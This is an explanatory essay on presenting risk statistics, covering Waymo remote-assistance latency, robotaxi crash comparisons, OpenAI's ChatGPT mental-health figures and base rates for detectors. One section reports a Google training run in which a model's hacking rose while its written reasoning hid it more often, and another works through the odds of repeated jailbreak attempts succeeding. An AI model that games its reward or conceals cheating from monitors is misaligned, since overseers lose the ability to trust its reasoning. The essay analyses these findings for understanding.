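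The source for both statements is a simulator study led by Stefan Neumeier, a German computer scientist. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023), the thesis that includes the study, defines teleoperated driving as a human controlling the vehicle from a distance. According to a summary of the results by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, a delay of 150 milliseconds did no significant harm, while a delay of 300 milliseconds clearly made driving worse in complex tasks, such as steering between pylons, but was often tolerable in simple or slow ones. "Dangerous" is therefore too strong a summary. The talk *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) even listed 300 milliseconds as a "tolerable latency", based on a user study.

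There is no agreed limit for remote driving either. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) reports that some researchers consider any delay over 170 milliseconds harmful, while others accept 500 for simple tasks at low speed. Researchers generally consider continuous driving unmanageable above 700. Crashes are too rare in most experiments to settle the matter. In Trautmannsheimer's simulator, 25 people crashed 2.3 times as often with 300 milliseconds of added delay as with 100, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so the extra delay may have had no effect.

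All of this evidence concerns people who are steering. Markey's staff conceded that no research or federal standard has identified a latency that would make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo's service gives advice, so judging it by the 300-millisecond finding applies a result about one task to another. Comparing the delay to a blink is a similar mistake, because it applies an everyday experience to a task that it doesn't resemble.

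The mismatch also runs the other way. Jernberg and Andersson's lowest delay for their remotely driven car, 155 milliseconds, is for a round trip, while Waymo's figures are for one direction. A reader who compares Waymo's 250 milliseconds with a limit of 300 may think that its overseas agents could just about drive the cars safely. But the round trip would take about 500 milliseconds, which is over the limit and a good reason for Waymo not to let them drive.

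The same experiments show why a driver's failure to notice a delay is poor evidence that it has no effect. Jernberg and Andersson had 88 people drive in simulators without knowing that the delay would change between laps, by up to 200 milliseconds. Only three said they had noticed a difference in delay. Others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or oversensitive steering. Most managed well after a little practice, so the delays were not necessarily harmful.

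### What the other companies disclosed

Markey's staff asked the companies follow-up questions, and their report gives these figures:

| Company | Usual one-way latency, in milliseconds | Worst case, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 to the car | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
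| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

This table doesn't support a ranking of the companies. The staff treated the usual figures as averages, although Waymo had supplied medians, which can be much lower. The companies may also have started and stopped timing at different points. In its original letter, Nuro promised a "total delay" of "just a few hundred milliseconds" but didn't define the term. May Mobility and Zoox drew criticism because their worst-case delays might be too long, while a company that disclosed no worst case gave critics no figure to challenge. Legislators who want candid answers should judge a company at least as harshly for not disclosing a figure as for reporting a high one.

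None of the figures in the table shows how long a car waits for a human. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is vague, but the others said less about the wait.

Waymo's McNamara wrote that the route through the network matters much more than physical distance, since the company's US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's staff replied that the higher overseas latency undermines this claim. It does weaken the claim, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so crossing 12,000 kilometres to the Philippines takes at least 60 milliseconds, a large part of the 100-millisecond gap. But the gap is still small compared with an exchange that takes seconds.

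### Wrong advice at a school bus

The best-documented failure of remote assistance had little to do with speed. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as the law requires. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there were no crashes.

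The agent was in Novi, Michigan, one of the US centres with the lower median latency. The NTSB has not published the delay for this incident, and Markey's staff wondered whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the car was standing still and several vehicles had time to pass the bus before the agent replied. The wrong answer sent the car past a bus that was loading children, while waiting ten more seconds for a correct answer would have delayed the car by ten seconds.

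The car in this case was acting correctly until a human gave it a wrong answer, which also shows a gap in the assurance that cars will reject unsafe advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It is much harder for the car to check the answer to a question it sent because its software was uncertain.

Wrong advice doesn't explain every such incident. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, Waymo acknowledged that its software could make cars stopped for a school bus drive off too early. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is now examining whether the software update was adequate, since most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update.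 The causes of those incidents are still unknown. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

Markey had asked each company to report any crash or near-miss to which remote assistance contributed. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin incident and treated such details as confidential. Latency was easier to disclose, but the share of wrong answers, and how often cars act on them, would be more useful for judging this service.

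### Rewriting the sentence

An honest version would begin with the time that Markey asked about and put the network delay in its place:

> When one of our cars asks an agent for advice, the answer takes a few seconds on average, and the slowest 1 in 100 answers take more than X seconds. Transmission typically takes 0.15 seconds each way for agents in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. We designed the car to drive itself in the meantime, or wait if it has stopped, and to avoid collisions without the agent's help. Agents sometimes give wrong answers, and our cars acted on Y of them last year.

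Only Waymo can fill in X and Y. If it won't publish them, it should say that it is withholding them, so that nobody mistakes the median for a limit. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be "Advice from a person takes a few seconds to arrive, and the car drives itself in the meantime."

A speaker who still wants a comparison could liken the exchange to asking a passenger to read a road sign. The answer takes seconds, the driver still does the driving, and everyone knows that a passenger can misread a sign.

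## Turning an error rate into something people can picture

Waymo has not published how often its remote agents give wrong advice. If it reported a rate of 1%, a listener would still need to know whether that meant 1% of questions or 1% of trips, how many questions a car asks in a year, and what the rate used to be. The wording matters too, because people react differently to "1%", "10 in 1,000" and "1 in 100", although the three are equal. Anyone explaining an error rate has to make these choices, and it helps to make them in that order.

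### What the rate is counted per

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often people show signs of a mental health crisis when they talk to its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives each estimate both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the shares of users into people, taking ChatGPT to have roughly 800 million users a week:

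| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

A health official who wants to know how many people may need help should use the figure for users, while a manager deciding how many reviewers to hire may care more about the figure for messages. The figure for messages sounds much more reassuring only because most people send many messages and one alarming message is enough to count the sender. The gap in the first row would probably be wider if OpenAI had used one definition throughout, because it counted users only if they gave explicit signs but counted messages with implicit signs too.

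"1.2 million people a week" is easier to picture than 0.15%, but it can mislead in new ways. Multiplying it by 52 gives 62 million a year, which would be right only if different people showed these signs every week. If the same people showed them every week, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million. Adding up the rows would also overcount, because some people show more than one kind of sign. And the figure isn't evidence that ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts, because people who already have them may turn to it for help.

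A rate's denominator includes the period it covers. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* (Waters, Foust and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 7% risk of breast cancer, which is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose that 1% of attempts to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions succeed, and that someone makes 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, the chatbot has a 99% chance of resisting each one. Its chance of resisting all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For any failure rate *p* and number of independent attempts *n*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

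The attacker succeeds once per series on average, because the success rates of the individual attempts add up to 100%. That sum is not the chance of succeeding at least once, since the attacker never succeeds in 37% of such series. They succeed exactly once in another 37% and more than once in the remaining 26%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can change the result a lot. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100 wordings, one of which always works while the rest never do. If the attacker picks one at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of success is 1%. If the attacker picks at random again before each of the 100 attempts, the chance is 63%. If the attacker tries every wording on the list, success is certain. The success rate per attempt is 1% in all three cases.

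In *Nines of safety*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2021) makes a similar point about a workforce in which trained workers never fail at a task and untrained workers always do. If a manager picks one worker at random, the chance of at least one failure is the same whether that worker does the task once or many times.

The success rate for single attempts isn't enough to reliably calculate the danger from a persistent attacker. Developers have to measure that danger by letting testers try many times and change their approach as they learn. A safety report should give the share of attacks that succeed on the first attempt and the share that succeed within a stated larger number of attempts. The first figure alone will reassure people too much if attackers can keep trying.

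OpenAI announced that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". That could mean that 95% of conversations contain no poor reply, or that 95% of replies are good. In the second case, if each reply independently has a 5% chance of being poor, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one poor reply.

### Relative and absolute change

A rise in risk from 3% to 4.5% can be correctly described as a relative increase of 50% or an absolute increase of 1.5 percentage points. This example appears in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of how to present health risks.

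People can't tell from a relative change alone how many cases are involved. Halving a 40% risk spares 20 people in every 100, while halving a 4% risk spares 2. Waters and colleagues warn that relative changes can make people expect more benefit or harm than is possible, so they recommend always giving the absolute risk as well.

OpenAI's headline claim was that its model now gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. The announcement doesn't give the earlier rate of such responses in real use. Suppose that each of the 1.2 million people in the table's first row received one relevant reply a week, and that 10% of these replies used to be poor. A 65% cut would reduce the number of poor replies from 120,000 a week to 42,000. If only 1% used to be poor, the same cut would reduce the number from 12,000 a week to 4,200.

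OpenAI did give absolute scores for its tests, each of which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. It reported the share of good replies, so the share of failures below is what remains:

| Topic | Failures in tests, before and after | Relative cut in tests | Relative cut in real use |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
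| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The failure rate for replies about suicide and self-harm fell from 23% to 9%. A company could describe that improvement as 14 percentage points, 18% more good replies or 61% fewer failures. The last sounds the most impressive, and it is a reasonable way to describe progress if both rates appear beside it.

The absolute scores can also mislead. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average use. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week. Relative cuts may carry over from tests to real use somewhat better, but not exactly. In the table, the cut for psychosis and mania was 89% in tests and 65% in real use.

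A relative change also needs a stated starting point. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. This figure can't be compared directly with the 65%, which is relative to the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released that August. It also depends on what counts as a failure, and the clinicians agreed with one another on this only 71% to 77% of the time.

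### When most alarms are false

If a detector catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the chance that a flagged message is harmful depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are harmful. Many people would call the detector 99% accurate and, overlooking the base rate, assume that a flagged message is almost certainly harmful.

Suppose the detector checks a million messages, of which 100 are harmful:

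- It flags 99 of the 100 harmful messages and misses one.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, which is 9,999.
- That makes 10,098 flags, of which 99 are right.

So only about 1% of the flags are right. If 100,000 of the million messages were harmful, the same detector would raise 108,000 flags, and 92% of them would be right.

Whether the detector is good enough depends on how it is used. If a company automatically suspends the sender of every flagged message, it will punish about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. The detector is excellent for choosing which messages people should read, because it cuts a million messages to about 10,000 and misses only one of the harmful ones. Reading those 10,000 at a minute each would take one person about four weeks of full-time work. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to reduce false alarms from 1 in 100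 harmless messages to about 1 in 10,000.

The explanation above uses natural frequencies. These are counts that start from a single group and split it into parts, so that the base rate is already included in them. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reserve the term for this kind of linked series. A lone statement such as "12 in 100" does not qualify, and studies that use the term for both have made the evidence look more contradictory than it is. Someone who has only the percentages must use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

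(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* describes the classic example, a problem from medicine in which 100 of 10,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80 of these women and for 950 of the 9,900 without cancer, so 7.8% of the women with a positive result have cancer.

Natural frequencies help people solve Bayesian reasoning problems, but most people still get them wrong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 24% of people answered correctly when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities. In their own study, Weber and colleagues found that many people turned the simple counts back into probabilities and got lost in the calculation.

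Groups with more relevant training or experience tend to do better. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students answered 45% of problems correctly with natural frequencies and 7% with probabilities. The figures for managers, in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, were 39% and 20%. So even with the better format, more than half of a professional audience will probably get the answer wrong if they have to work it out themselves. The writer can avoid this by doing the calculation for them and writing "about 1 in 100 flags is right", with the counts beside it for anyone who wants to check.

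*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial, found that natural frequencies were a good way to explain a single test but that odds did better for several tests in a row. In the detector example, the odds that a message is harmful start at 1 to 9,999. A harmful message is 99 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds by 99, making them 1 to 101. A flag from a second, equally good detector multiplies them by 99 again, making them 99 to 101, or nearly even. This works only if the two detectors' errors are independent. If both wrongly flag the same jokes, the second flag adds little information.

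OpenAI's estimates of distressed users face the same difficulty. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The detector example has the same base rate. The announcement doesn't include the share of OpenAI's flags that are wrong or the share of real cases it misses. If its system wrongly flagged 0.1% of 800 million users, that would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million people. If it missed many cases, the true number could be higher than 1.2 million. OpenAI called its figures initial estimates and said they might change materially.

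### Percentages, "x in 1,000" and "1 in x"

The share of users who show suicidal signs can be written as 0.15%, 15 in 10,000 or about 1 in 667. In one of the Covid-19 experiments by Freeman and colleagues, people thought the same risk was higher when they read it as a frequency than as a percentage. Writing it as "x in 100" raised their perception of the risk by 11 percentage points, "x in 1,000" by 13 and "1 in x" by 30. The smallest risk in that experiment was 0.1%, and the researchers suspected that the effect shrinks as risks get smaller.

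The "1 in x" effect also appears outside health. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* reports an experiment in which 534 people read about an increase in immigration. When the increase was written as "1 in x", 76.5% of readers called it high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who read a percentage. Pighin (2023) found that the format also changes choices. People were less willing to enter a lottery when their chance of losing was written as "1 in x" than when the same chance was written with larger numbers, such as 10 in 50 instead of 1 in 5. The effect held even when the lottery was the better bet on average, but disappeared when the lottery's advantage was larger.

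A speaker can therefore alarm people with "1 in x" or calm them with a percentage, without changing the facts. Describing the good outcome instead of the bad one also calms people. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* tested both choices with a flu vaccine that could cause fever. People expected fever more when they read frequencies instead of percentages, and when the wording was negative instead of positive. Each effect accounted for 8% to 10% of the variation in answers. Waters and colleagues recommend stating both outcomes, for example a 5% chance of cancer and a 95% chance of avoiding it.

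No format is neutral, so it makes sense to choose the one that makes the reader's task easiest. Many readers need to compare two rates, and "1 in x" makes this harder because a larger x means a smaller risk. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people can calculate differences more easily from rates such as 15 per 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in x". Ancker and colleagues found that calculation is easier when the rates have the same denominator.

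Experiments disagree about whether people remember percentages or frequencies better, but one large study in the review by Ancker and colleagues found that recall gets worse with each digit after the decimal point. For OpenAI's figures, "15 in 10,000 users and 5 in 10,000 messages" avoids decimals and makes the threefold gap easier to see than "1 in 667 users and 1 in 2,000 messages" does.

Most of this research is about health. Both reviews rated most of the evidence as weak or insufficient, often because too few studies were comparable. The advice to use matching denominators is among the better supported recommendations.

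### OpenAI's claim, rewritten

OpenAI led with the 65% to 80% reduction. For suicide and self-harm, a fairer version would be:

> We tested our new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its replies fell short of our standards in 9 out of 100 cases, compared with 23 out of 100 for the August version. We estimate that such failures have fallen by 65% in real use, where conversations are usually easier, but we are not publishing how common they still are. In a typical week about 15 in every 10,000 users, or 1.2 million people, have a conversation that we flag for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of these flags are wrong, and we miss some real cases.

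This is longer and less flattering, though every number in it comes from OpenAI's announcement or from The Decoder's conversion. Without the admission in the third sentence, readers will probably assume that the 9 in 100 applies to the 1.2 million. If OpenAI knows the failure rate in real use, it should replace the admission with that rate.

### The 61% fall in Google's training run

Seeing fewer warning signs is good news only if those signs still track the problem. In October 2026, Google gave an unusually clear example of a case where they did not. Models sometimes exploit a loophole in how their work is scored instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, so developers can check that reasoning for admissions of cheating.

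Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reader given only the first figure could wrongly conclude that the model had largely stopped cheating. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the 61% fall.

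Counts make it easier to see how these percentages fit together. Suppose that the model had committed 1,000 hacks in some period at the start of training, and that the number rose by 26%, in line with the signs:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned hacks fell by only 10%. "Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%" would be a poor summary, because the 61% refers to how often certain terms appeared, not how many hacks the model mentioned.

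The 36.4% is also easy to misread because it is a share of hacks, not of all the model's solutions. If 5% of solutions had been hacks at the start, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 6 in 1,000 solutions to 23 in 1,000. That would still be worrying, but much less common than secret cheating in a third of all solutions. Google also said that this was a small run and not part of any production model, so none of the figures measures how often the released Gemini 4 Argon cheats.

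### Nines of safety

Engineers often describe reliability in nines. A service that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Tao proposed using the same unit for any risk of a very bad outcome. If the chance of that outcome is *q*, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *q*, so each extra nine means the outcome is ten times less likely. A 98% success rate is about 1.7 nines.

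Tao argues that the unit is useful because percentages hide important differences near 100%. Success rates of 98% and 99% look almost the same, yet the second means half as many failures, a difference of 0.3 nines. Rates of 50% and 51% differ by only 0.01 nines. The arithmetic is also convenient. Repeating a risk ten times subtracts about one nine, and going from a daily risk to a yearly one subtracts 2.6. A precaution that prevents 90% of failures adds one nine if it works independently of the other precautions.

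These rules are approximations. By the rule for repetition, 100 attempts at two nines (99%) each leave no nines, meaning certain failure, but the actual chance of at least one failure is 63%. Tao warns that the rule is unreliable in such cases and when risks are correlated.

Nines have more serious drawbacks for a general audience. "Three nines" sounds excellent, but as Tao points out, most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 0.1% chance of crashing. Tao's definition requires a stated group of people and period of time, and a slogan such as "five nines of safety" usually omits both. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in every 100,000 has five nines of safety per answer, but if it gives a billion answers a day, 10,000 of them are dangerous.

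An added nine is also a relative change, so it has the same weakness. Going from one nine to two prevents 900 failures in every 10,000 attempts, while going from three to four prevents 9. Tao suggests judging a precaution by how many nines it adds, which is a good way to compare precautions against the same risk. An official deciding which of several risks to spend money on also needs to know how many failures each precaution would prevent.

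Claims of many nines also need a lot of evidence. A system that fails once in 1,000 independent attempts still has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of three nines (99.9% reliability) with the usual 95% confidence, and about 300,000 for five nines. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those of the tests.

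## Saying that a machine is safer than a person

In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer claimed that its cars had "10x fewer" crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities (Peña, 2026). A tenfold fall in a risk adds one nine of reliability. The testimony also reported 12 times fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 5 times fewer that injured anyone, but it gave no crash counts or uncertainty intervals.

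Two weeks later, McNamara's letter to Senator Markey restated the first figure as 90% fewer serious-injury crashes for Waymo's cars over 127 million miles, "a tenfold increase in safety". Those miles ended in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Peña had also told the senators that the cars had driven nearly 200 million miles, and a listener could easily have assumed that the crash comparison covered all of them.

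### From tenfold to twentyfold

The conversion from 90% to tenfold is correct. If human drivers would have had 100 crashes, 90% fewer leaves 10, and 100 is ten times 10. For any reduction *r*, the multiple is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), which grows very fast as *r* approaches 100%:

| Reduction | Crashes left out of 100 | Multiple |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |
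| 99% | 1 | 100 |

Going from 90% to 95% prevents only 5 more crashes in every 100, but it doubles the multiple.

Waymo soon did this. In September 2026 it published data on 271 million miles, up to the end of June, and Carscoops reported the main result in its headline, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. Waymo also expressed the 95% as "20x fewer". Anyone who remembered "tenfold" from February might think the cars had become twice as safe in seven months.

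The crash counts give little reason to think so. Waymo reported 55 fewer serious crashes than it would expect from human drivers, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Three months earlier, the figures in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) implied about 48 expected crashes and also 3 actual ones. At Waymo's latest estimate of the human rate, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 27 over the 127 million miles in McNamara's letter, and 90% fewer would again be about 3.

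The number of serious crashes seems to have stayed at three while the cars drove another 144 million miles. That is an impressive record, but it is weak evidence that the cars improved. If their risk had been constant, there would still have been about a one in ten chance of all three crashes falling within the first 127 million miles.

Three crashes are also too few to give a precise multiple. If the human rate is exactly right, the 95% uncertainty interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, or from about 7 to about 90 as a multiple. Two more serious crashes would turn "20x" into "12x", and Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time.

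A count of crashes prevented is harder to misread. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

### A count by insurers' researchers

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers first had to deal with the fact that human drivers' crashes are less fully reported than those of driverless cars. Companies that run driverless cars had to report almost any contact to the federal road safety regulator, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. About half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone.

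The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a human was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

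Only Waymo published its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for its cars. They compared it with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas and years, and excluded freeway driving from both rates.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
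| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% uncertainty interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The overall human rate gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven little. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead barely changes the result, giving a reduction of 67%.

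It would be very misleading to say that "Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers in Austin", even though that correctly describes one row, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The data are compatible with anything from 87% lower to almost four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the Austin area, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

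The study's main weakness is that its result depends on the researchers' judgement of brief and often partly redacted accounts. But they counted every "maybe" as a crash, which raised Waymo's rate. Counting only the 25 they were sure of would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate.

Claims Journal wrote in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the comparison "wasn't even close". Teoh and colleagues were more careful, writing that crashing less often than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe", and that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo enters later.

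### Why 68%, 82% and 95% can all be right

These percentages refer to crashes of different severity:

| Crashes counted | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any that people would report to the police | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Any with an injury | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
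| Any with an injury | Waymo, 271 million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, 271 million miles | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars seem to have avoided a larger share of severe crashes than of minor ones. One likely reason is that in many of their remaining crashes, another vehicle bumps into them, which an automated driver can do little to prevent. In the IIHS data, 28 of the 64 Waymo cars were stopped when the crash happened. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, though this estimate is based on two crashes. They were hit from behind at a rate only 40% lower, and the interval for that estimate includes no difference.

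The two percentages for injury crashes are nearly the same, which is reassuring because they come from such different methods. But Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is two and a half times the institute's, and its rate for its own cars is higher by nearly the same factor. Waymo counts any injury that anyone alleges, whereas the institute's researchers usually left out a crash if someone complained of pain and then went home. For the human rate, Waymo also adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the busier neighbourhoods where its cars do most of their driving.

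The two human crash rates differ widely in San Francisco, where the institute found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo found 6.71. The institute's area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city itself. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but comparing its cars' rate of 0.67 with the institute's human rate would give a reduction of only 47%. Waymo's human crash rate better reflects the streets its cars use, so it is probably the better comparison, but it depends on a statistical model of how risk varies from place to place. The institute's rate is simpler and easier to check.

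The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. But readers can easily apply the correction twice. Carscoops argued that robotaxis are probably even safer than Waymo's figures suggest because 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, but the 82% figure already includes this correction. The argument works only for Waymo's figures on serious injuries and airbag deployments, which are uncorrected.

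### Which humans, and where

In all these studies, "human drivers" means everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right group to compare with for a legislator who wants to know what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced a random sample of the traffic, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo needs a comparison with other careful drivers.

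Nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. A hypothetical example suggests how much leaving out other drivers might change the comparison with Waymo. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of the miles and have 30% of the serious crashes. Everyone else's crash rate per mile is then 71% of the average, and Waymo's 95% reduction becomes 93%. The 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes would shrink more, to 55%, if drunk drivers had the same share of those crashes.

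The human's car may also be older, and newer cars have better brakes and warning systems. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so limiting the comparison to newer cars changed the result little.

The driver's country may matter more. *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), from the February hearing, notes that driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia. If the same ratio holds for serious injuries, a car with 95% fewer of them than US drivers has 90% fewer than Australian drivers, and "20x" becomes "10x". This doesn't predict how Waymo's cars would do in Australia, since they might also crash less there. But the average US driver is easier to beat than the average driver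 in many rich countries.

Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas without much snow. It leaves out freeways, where the company says it still has too few miles. Peña told the Senate that the comparison was with humans driving "in the same conditions", which is an overstatement because Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day. It lacks hourly figures for human mileage, and crash rates are higher late at night. Not adjusting for time of day could well make Waymo look worse than it should. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which may be because robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

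### Empty cars and blame

A car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Four-fifths of the crashes involving empty cars damaged only property, compared with just over half of the crashes involving occupied cars. Some of the reduction in injuries is therefore due to cars being empty.

Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off also fell by 82%. This is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the result. Empty cars still matter to a passenger, though, who wants to know the risk in an occupied car. Neither Waymo nor the institute can calculate that risk, because no one has published figures for miles with and without passengers.

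Empty cars also add traffic. Waymo argues on its website that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. That figure is too low. If Waymo's cars crash a fifth as often as human drivers, crashes would increase only if more than five Waymo miles replaced each human mile, an increase in driving of over 400%.

Both studies count crashes regardless of who was to blame. The institute's researchers thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. A company could divide those 10 by its mileage, compare the result with the rate of all human crashes and announce a reduction of 95%. That comparison would be unfair, because many of the human drivers weren't to blame for their crashes either.

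### "5.5 times worse than a human driver"

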